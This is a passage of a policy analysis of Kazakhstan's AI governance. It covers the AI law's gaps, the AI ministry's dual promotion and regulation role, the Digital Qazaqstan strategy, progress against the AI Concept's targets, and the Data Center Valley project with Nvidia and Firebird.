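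Audit requirements are also limited. Owners must have a high-risk system audited if they want it on a list of "trusted" systems, which the agency for each industry compiles. Khamidullina and Greshnikov, lawyers at the Kazakhstani firm Aequitas, say audits are also mandatory for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure.

The law bans systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions, exploit their age or disability, or use biometric data to sort them by race or belief for discriminatory purposes. It also bans scoring people on their social behaviour and detecting their emotions without consent, but other laws may make exceptions to these two bans. Human oversight is weaker than the Concept's principles suggest, because the law recognises a class of "high autonomy" systems whose decisions nobody can correct or cancel, and leaves the rules for them to other laws.

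The law will probably be hard to enforce. In *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (2026), the lawyers Khamidullina and Greshnikov mainly criticize it for defining owners and users but not developers, distributors or integrators (firms that build another company's model into a product). If a bank used an OpenAI model that a local firm had adapted, the law would not make clear who was responsible for a bad decision. The Civil Code has no special rules for harm caused by autonomous systems, and the two lawyers consider it virtually impossible under current law to prove that a particular programmer or owner was at fault when complex machine learning caused the harm. They also describe the fines as insignificant for medium and large businesses, which may suffer more from damage to their reputation.

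The ministry also deals with an advisory council. In December 2024 Tokayev told the government to create an AI Development Council with international experts (Tengrinews, 2024). The Concept had already provided for an advisory council, but the AI law does not mention one. Such a council may influence the ministry through its access to the president, but under the AI law it cannot block a regulation or require the ministry to explain a decision.

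### Promotion and regulation in one ministry

Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan Bets on AI to Power Its Next Growth Phase* argues for a single ministry because AI policy involves data, infrastructure, education, security and industry, which agencies tend to handle separately. It also praises the government for following the Concept with a ministry, computing power and a law. Khamidullina and Greshnikov expect clear rules to make the country more predictable for investors, so a ministry that wants more AI businesses has some reason to regulate well.

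Caspian Post also gives the main counterargument, that outsiders need to be able to see and check what an institution does when it both promotes AI and helps write the rules for it. Kazakhstan's ministry decides which groups get priority access to state computing power, and it may also supervise the same firms as owners of AI systems. It must also spread AI through government while deciding what precautions government systems need. Strict rules would slow AI adoption, which the president and cabinet use to judge the ministry.

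The case for coordination is convincing, but it does not require the ministry to also supervise companies. A deputy prime minister could make agencies share their data while a separate regulator checked whether AI products were safe and lawful. A small country might reasonably decide that it has too few specialists for two bodies, and the Concept named a shortage of specialists as a risk. Outside checks matter more if one body does both jobs. The Supreme Audit Chamber can examine how the ministry spends money, but its reports usually come years later, and the AI law creates no independent body to review the ministry's regulatory decisions.

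### Digital Qazaqstan

The ministry's main task is now Digital Qazaqstan, the national strategy that Tokayev approved by Decree No. 1311 on 9 June 2026. In late 2025 Prime Minister Bektenov told agencies to finish a draft by 31 December. According to the Government of Kazakhstan, the ministry planned at that stage to cover ten areas through "icebreaker projects", each with its own deadlines and performance measures. The approved strategy has three directions: citizens, business and the state apparatus.

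The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan has adopted the National Strategy "Digital Qazaqstan" until 2029* sets out plans for citizens, business and government. Citizens would receive benefits and services without having to apply, and a "Social Wallet" would combine social support and health tools. Children would receive personalised AI education from an early age. For business, the strategy covers farming, construction, finance, oil and gas, and small firms. Its largest project is the Data Center Valley, a cluster of data centres with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Private investors and foreign technology companies would help build it. Officials would use data analysis to draft rules and plan budgets, and AI would take over routine procedures. The decree also aims at "technological sovereignty", according to a summary by ITA (2026).

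The government expects the strategy to add an average of 1.5 percentage points to annual GDP growth by the end of 2029 and to involve $10.5–16.5 billion of investment over three years. As with Digital Kazakhstan's productivity targets, it will be hard to tell how much of any growth is due to the strategy, because GDP also depends on oil prices, harvests and other factors.

The strategy would also extend smart-city standards to at least 70% of the urban population. The government hopes to use AI and "behavioral video analytics" to cut incident response times by a third. Depending on how cities use it, such analysis could come close to the social scoring and emotion detection that the AI law bans unless another law permits them. The ministry that promotes these systems would also supervise them.

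In August 2026 Bektenov approved an action plan for the strategy. According to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Government approves Action Plan to implement Digital Qazaqstan National Strategy through 2029*, the plan aims to cut the time it takes to deliver public services and social support by at least 50% by 2029, and to bring at least 70% of fuel and energy assets under digital monitoring. At least 80% of ordinary commercial banks should join a secure data exchange system by 2028. Some of the plan's targets overlap with the Concept's.

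| Subject | Concept, 2024 | Strategy, June 2026 | Action plan, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT exports by 2029 | $1.8 billion | At least double | At least 50% growth |
| Universities and colleges | 60% teach AI by 2029 | — | 80% use AI in education by 2028 |
| Public knowledge | 60% aware of AI products by 2029 | At least 20% literate in generative AI | 80% of graduates have basic AI skills by 2029 |
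| Startups worth $1 billion | — | At least three | — |

The strategy aims to at least double IT service exports, but the action plan, published about two months later, projects growth of at least 50%. The government's summaries give no base year for either figure. To reach the Concept's $1.8 billion, exports would have to start at $900 million if they doubled, or at $1.2 billion if they grew by 50%. The startup target is more modest than Madiyev's promise of five in 2024.

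Under another target in the action plan, digital and AI projects should contribute "up to 5%" a year to growth in operating earnings at companies owned by Samruk-Kazyna. This target is almost impossible to miss, because even a 1% contribution would meet it.

The president's office has a larger role in this work than in the Concept, under which the ministry reports to the government once a year. On 13 October 2025 Tokayev approved a national plan for carrying out his September address. The plan included drafting Digital Qazaqstan by March 2026. Decree No. 1042 requires the heads of central and local state bodies to ensure that their measures are carried out strictly and on time. The Presidential Administration oversees them, and the government must send it progress reports each February and July. The government had already approved digitalisation performance measures for individual officials,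 covering agency heads and their "digital deputies", in Resolution No. 1157 of 31 December 2024.

This makes it harder for a minister to ignore a deadline, but it doesn't make the reported results more reliable. Agencies can close many of the measures in the October plan by sending "information" to the Presidential Administration, much as they could under Digital Kazakhstan by reporting on them. The plan also includes creating the AI ministry by September 2025, though Tokayev had already created it before he approved the plan.

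According to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan is Forming the Technological Foundation of the Digital Economy*, Madiyev listed several other new laws for the ministry to work with in mid-2026: the Digital Code, laws on digital assets and cybersecurity, and a law on the telecoms and data centre market. A new constitution also protects citizens' digital rights and personal data.

### Whether the Concept is still in force

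Officials had planned to replace the Concept in some form before Tokayev announced the ministry. In April 2025 Gizzat Baitursynov, who chaired the AI committee, said the government was preparing to upgrade it into a strategy, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan to Develop National AI Strategy This Year*. Digital Qazaqstan now covers many of the same subjects and also runs until 2029. As a presidential decree, it outranks the Concept, which is a government resolution.

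It is unclear whether the government has repealed or amended the Concept. Its announcements of the strategy and action plan do not mention it. When the government dropped its national project on technology in 2023, it issued a formal repeal with a fixed date. Without a similar act, Resolution No. 592 would remain in force alongside Digital Qazaqstan, and the AI ministry would inherit the old ministry's duty to report on the Concept by 1 February each year, next in 2027.

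## Results so far against the Concept's targets

By early December 2026 the government had delivered most of what the Concept promised by a fixed date, though some of it came late or in a different form. Few public figures are available for the eight target indicators.

| Measure | Deadline | Delivered | Size or use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KazLLM | December 2024 | Model built; officials now promote another, AlemLLM | Planned at 7 and 13 billion | Delivered |
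| Advisory council on AI | December 2024 | Presidential council, in place by January 2026 | — | Probably late |
| First supercomputer | July 2025 | Alem.Cloud, 2025 | 86th in the world | Delivered in the planned year |
| Astana AI centre | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Alem.ai, in place by January 2026 | More than 40 official delegations | Delivered |
| AI law | December 2025 | Signed on 17 November 2025 | — | Met |
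| Data centre | December 2025 | No separate opening announced | — | Unclear |
| Second supercomputer | December 2026 | Al-Farabium, 2025 | Academic cluster | Early, if it counts |

The figure for Alem.ai comes from a mid-2026 speech by Madiyev, which the Government of Kazakhstan published. He called the centre a platform for "technological diplomacy". Under the Concept, the centre was meant mainly for students, researchers and startups, and a count of visiting delegations provides little information about those groups.

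### Supercomputers and language models

Alem.Cloud runs on Nvidia H200 chips and ranks 86th in the TOP500, a list of the world's most powerful supercomputers, according to the government's April 2026 review, *Поручения Президента по цифровизации*. The rank doesn't show whether the machine reached the exaflop the Concept promised, because the TOP500 tests high-precision arithmetic. It does show a large improvement, since even the slowest machines on recent lists exceed 2,000 teraflops, while Kazakhstan's five academic supercomputers had about 72 teraflops combined in 2024.

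The second cluster, Al-Farabium, started operating at the Digital Bridge forum in 2025, with Tokayev present. Scientists and students can use it to train language models, analyse medical data or develop industrial software. *Kazakhstan AI Country Report* (Жамалов, Ибрагимов and colleagues, 2026) lists the cluster as a project of the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom, so it may not be the second phase planned in the Concept. A third cluster was in development in November 2026.

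Madiyev said that startups, universities, agencies and companies were using the machines, but he did not say how many users there were or how computing time was divided among them. Those figures matter because startups would gain little if ministries took most of the capacity. In an interview with Shayakhmetova (2026), *Kazakhstan Can Build on Its Strengths, Advance Digital Entrepreneurs, Says NVIDIA's VP*, Nvidia vice-president Rev Lebaredian described access for entrepreneurs, researchers and students as part of Kazakhstan's "next step".

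The April review does not mention KazLLM. It presents AlemLLM as the national language model, working in Kazakh and Russian and adapted to Kazakhstan's laws and official paperwork. eGov AI, an assistant on the e-government portal, runs on AlemLLM and answered more than two million requests in the first quarter of 2026. Жамалов and colleagues report that ISSAI received a grant from Google to adapt Gemma 3, one of Google's open models, to Kazakh. The country therefore has at least three efforts to build a model that handles Kazakh well. The official accounts include no test results comparing these models with each other or with foreign ones. Such results would help the government decide which efforts to keep funding.

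### The target indicators

The table adds the Concept's export forecast and index ranking to the eight indicators. "Unreported" means the official reviews and the country report give no figure.

| Indicator | 2025 target | 2026 target | Latest figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets collected | 40 | 60 | — | Unreported |
| AI products developed on the National AI Platform | 5 | 10 | More than 50 AI agents in ministries | Probably met |
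| Universities and colleges teaching AI | 20% | 30% | — | Unreported |
| Public awareness | 20% | 30% | — | Unreported |
| Academic papers | 50 | 100 | — | Unreported |
| AI patents | 3 | 5 | — | Unreported |
| Successful companies as a share of AI startups | 5% | 10% | — | Unreported |
| AI products introduced through acceleration | 5 | 10 | — | Unreported |
| IT exports | $1 billion | $1.2 billion | About $1 billion | 2025 probably met, 2026 unreported |
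| Oxford Insights index | Up one place per category | Up one place per category | Up 16 places overall | Overall rank rose |

The ministry was due to submit progress reports on the Concept to the government on 1 February 2025 and 1 February 2026. Neither seems to be public. The former Ministry of Digital Development, Innovations and Aerospace Industry did publish such a report on the 2023 concept for digital transformation, with a table giving the plan, the actual result and a comment for each measure. The current ministry could publish the same kind of table for AI with little extra work.

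The number of datasets is still unknown, but much of the raw material appears to be scattered, judging by the government's instructions. On 6 October 2026 Bektenov told the energy ministry to complete a digital inventory of its main facilities by the end of the year, and the industry ministry to gather production data in one store. He gave the national railway company a month to finish handing over its freight and passenger data, according to Nomad's *В Правительстве рассмотрели исполнение поручений Президента по реализации мероприятий стратегии Digital Qazaqstan* (2026). Energy and transport are both priority industries in the Concept. The AI ministry has written the rules and guidelines for data management that were due in December 2025.

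**Products on the platform.** Officials use the National AI Platform to build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence), translate documents, take minutes and draft official letters. The April review counts more than 50 agents in ministries, including some that check satellite images for flood risks. It doesn't give the number built on the platform, but one in five would meet the 2026 target. Most of the known users are civil servants, though under the Concept, startups and laboratories were also supposed to develop products there.

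The number of products also doesn't measure their quality. A 2025 presentation on the website of ITU, the United Nations telecoms agency, described several of the state's assistants, including one, apparently for tax questions, that was accurate only 60% of the time. Another, for doctors, records a patient's complaints and suggests a diagnosis. It was being tested in the Akmola region.

e-Otinish, the assistant for citizens' appeals, began operating on 19 May 2025. It had processed about 34,000 appeals by the time of the presentation and more than two million by mid-2026. Adoption was rapid, but "processed" could mean anything from sorting a letter to drafting the reply. Officials have not said how often staff had to correct the results.

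**Universities and public awareness.** No figure is available for the share of universities and colleges teaching AI. Google has trained lecturers and helped some universities introduce AI courses. The government also planned to open Qazaq AI Research University on 1 September 2026. The Concept had called for an AI school within an existing university by May 2025, so the new university may be a later, larger version of that school. No survey of public awareness has appeared.

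**Papers and patents.** The 2025 target of 50 papers was not far above the level before the Concept, but the 2026 target of 100 is a much larger step. Жамалов and colleagues give some reason for doubt, concluding that the country needs to do more in research, patenting and venture investment. Mastercard and other companies backed their report, and Madiyev wrote the foreword, so they had little incentive to exaggerate the weaknesses.

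**Startups and industry.** The government has not said how many AI startups count as successful. Products in industry are also hard to count. In October Bektenov gave the industry ministry two months to choose the firms and processes that should adopt domestic digital products first. He set a deadline of the end of 2028 for digital twins of 12 main oil and gas fields, which are computer models that follow a real site. Adoption in industry therefore seems to be behind adoption in government offices.

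The best-known gain outside the ministries is in schools. According to the April review, AI monitoring of meals in 6,700 schools saved up to 30% of the budget in some regions. As with Digital Kazakhstan's productivity figures, it is unclear how much of this came from the technology. Checking suppliers' invoices more often might have saved part of the money.

**Exports.** IT service exports are the strongest result. The April review puts them at $1 billion, with customers in 111 countries. It gives no year, but the figure matches the Concept's forecast for 2025. World Bank data in the country report show exports of information and communication services rising from $132 million in 2019 to $881 million in 2024. That category is broader than the Concept's because it includes telecoms, but the growth is too large for the difference in definition to explain all of it. Most of the growth came before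 the Concept could have had much effect. Nobody has published a separate figure for AI exports.

The 2029 export target has become less clear. Жамалов and colleagues give it as $5 billion, the figure Madiyev used in 2024, rather than the Concept's $1.8 billion. Exports would have to grow by about 50% a year from 2025 to reach $5 billion.

Kazakhstan ranked 72nd in the Oxford Insights index in 2023. It rose 16 places between 2024 and 2025, into the top 60 of 195 governments. Some of that rise probably reflects real changes, such as the AI law and the supercomputers, and some may come from the index's new categories.

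### Standards and the plan on general AI

Kazakhstan has also approved its first seven national AI standards. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan has approved national standards for artificial intelligence* describes them as a step in implementing the Concept. They cover basic terms, system architecture, risk management and the analysis of large datasets. One of them, ST RK ISO/IEC 5339, is the national version of an international standard on AI applications. Adopting international standards is quicker than writing new ones and makes it easier for local firms to sell abroad. The standards will improve safety more if agencies require the AI systems they buy to meet them.

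There is no public record of the yearly plan on the risks of artificial general intelligence. Under measure 37, the four responsible bodies should have produced plans for 2024 and 2025 and be finishing one for 2026. The government's April review discusses cyberattacks and leaks of personal data, but not loss of control over AI or other dangers from much more capable systems. The plans may exist but be secret, since the National Security Committee and the defence ministry are among the four bodies. Secrecy would be reasonable for some content, such as weaknesses in military systems, but it would leave universities, companies and the AI ministry's own regulators without guidance on what to prepare for.

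### Training programmes

Officials have announced several training programmes but few results. In 2024 Madiyev promised to train 10,000 "talents" and 1,000 AI specialists a year, and to support 100 AI startups and 10 scientific projects, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan. By January 2026 the state had launched AI-Sana, AI Corporate and AI Qyzmet, which teaches civil servants to use data in their decisions. Tomorrow School trains adults as AI specialists, and TUMO offers technology classes to people aged 12 to 18.

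The government has also started a mass AI literacy programme with a target of one million people. This is a fifth of the five million Madiyev promised in 2024, though the two figures may refer to different kinds of course.

The official accounts give neither enrolment nor completion figures for Tech Orda, AI-Sana or AI Qyzmet. Tech Orda was supposed to reserve a share of its vouchers for AI by August 2024, but even a full count of those vouchers would measure only enrolment. The clearest completion figures are for the AI ministry's own staff. The ministry has trained 300 employees in AI skills, and more than 180 have finished a course in "vibe coding" (writing software by describing it to an AI model in ordinary language).

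The difference between enrolment and completion will be especially important for the mass programme, because a million people could register for a free online course without most of them finishing it. The ministry could show this difference by publishing how many people started, finished and passed a test in every programme.

### Data Center Valley and Nvidia

Data Center Valley, the largest computing project, was not in the Concept. Tokayev announced it in January 2026, and builders are now at work in Ekibastuz, a coal town in the north-east. *Kazakhstan's Data Center Valley Targets 1 GW Capacity by 2029* (Birbayeva, 2026) described the state of the first phase on 6 November.

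| Data centre | Capacity | Progress | Planned opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 68 megawatts | Laying foundations | Second quarter of 2027 |
| Firebird AI | 164 megawatts | 70% of excavation complete | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 72 megawatts | — | Fourth quarter of 2027 |

Firebird, an American AI infrastructure company backed by Nvidia, signed agreements with Kazakhstan in June 2026 worth up to $10 billion, according to *Kazakhstan signs $10bn AI deal with Nvidia-backed Firebird* (Stan, 2026). For the second phase, the government has preliminary agreements with Firebird and two other companies for 480 megawatts and is negotiating with three more for another 240 megawatts.

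The investment figures vary widely. A ministry press release of 19 October, reprinted in Nomad's *Жаслан Мадиев ознакомился с ходом строительства Data Center Valley в Экибастузе* (2026), gave the expected total as about $10 billion in one paragraph and about $5 billion in another, without explaining the difference. Less than three weeks later, officials estimated $115 billion over 20 years, which may include replacing the chips several times. The press release also described the first phase as fully reserved at 215 megawatts, although the three data centres will have 304.

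Kazakhtelecom, now run by former digital minister Bagdat Mussin, is responsible for Data Center Valley together with the AI ministry. Mussin presents the project as a way to turn cheap energy into a new export, with electricity from 2.5 US cents per kilowatt-hour. Madiyev expects up to $3.1 billion a year in export revenue. If officials count this as IT exports, the project alone could exceed the Concept's 2029 forecast of $1.8 billion, even if Kazakhstan exports no AI products of its own. Rented computing power would therefore be worth reporting separately from software.

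Electricity supply is the main practical doubt. Kazakhstan used 124.6 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and generated 123.1 billion (Kemelova, 2026, *Kazakhstan's Data Center Ambitions Come Down to Power and Water*). One gigawatt of data centres running all year would use almost 8.8 billion more, or 7% of the 2025 total. Nabi Aitzhanov, chairman of the grid operator KEGOC, expects a surplus of 2.8 gigawatts in 2029 even with the data centres. But that surplus depends on very fast construction, because the energy ministry plans to add 13 gigawatts by then, and peak demand in 2025 was only 17.7 gigawatts. In October, Tokayev called current output clearly insufficient for the country's plans.

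Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made his planned visit on 23 October 2026, his first to Kazakhstan. He met Tokayev, who awarded him the Order of Dostyk, and proposed making the country a global hub for "physical AI", meaning robots, autonomous machines and industrial equipment, according to Birbayeva's *NVIDIA CEO Proposes Kazakhstan as Global Hub for Physical AI* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *NVIDIA'nın CEO'su Huang, Kazakistan'ın küresel bir fiziksel yapay zeka merkezi olabileceğini söyledi* (2026) reported that he also answered Madiyev's questions at Alem.ai. Euronews' *Nvidia CEO sees Kazakhstan as potential AI hub for Europe* (2026) quoted him as saying that the country's growing capacity could make it a major hub for Europe.

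Huang's interest is a good sign for investors, but his praise is weak evidence that the plan will work, because he sells the chips such a hub would need. Birbayeva's account of the meeting mentions no new contract. A more concrete sign is the plan to install systems with Nvidia's Vera Rubin architecture, which ServerNews' *Казахстан расширит мощности ИИ ЦОД на чипах NVIDIA* (2026) reported on the day of the visit.

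### Outside checks and the ministry's own criticism

Almost all the figures since 2025 come from the government or from companies that work with it. The Supreme Audit Chamber's last major findings on digital spending concerned cases from 2015 to 2024, so they cover at most the Concept's first months. The April review mentions strict liability for personal data leaks and an eGov app function that lets people see who has requested their data and withdraw consent. It gives no figures for leaks or penalties, so it is hard to judge whether these measures work.

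The official accounts also sometimes disagree. According to the April review, moving all state information systems to a single platform, QazTech, had cut development times from several years to between 6 and 18 months. In his mid-2026 speech, Madiyev said that 108 central agency systems would move to the platform by the end of 2027. The shorter times can therefore apply only to systems that had already moved or had been built on QazTech from the start.

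In October 2026 Madiyev told the government that regions were introducing drone infrastructure, water management and AI diagnosis, but "there is no systematic approach yet", according to 365info.kz's *Жаслан Мадиев рассказал как продвигается цифровизация регионов* (2026). Each region was developing its own products, which did not work together. He praised Astana and wanted to connect the regional projects through shared data, computing power and control centres.

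Madiyev put smart-city coverage at 25% of the urban population, with plans for 50% in 2027 and 70% in 2028. He did not define coverage, so a city with AI traffic lights on one street could count the same as one that manages its transport, water and emergency services together. He said few cities have reached that level of integration.
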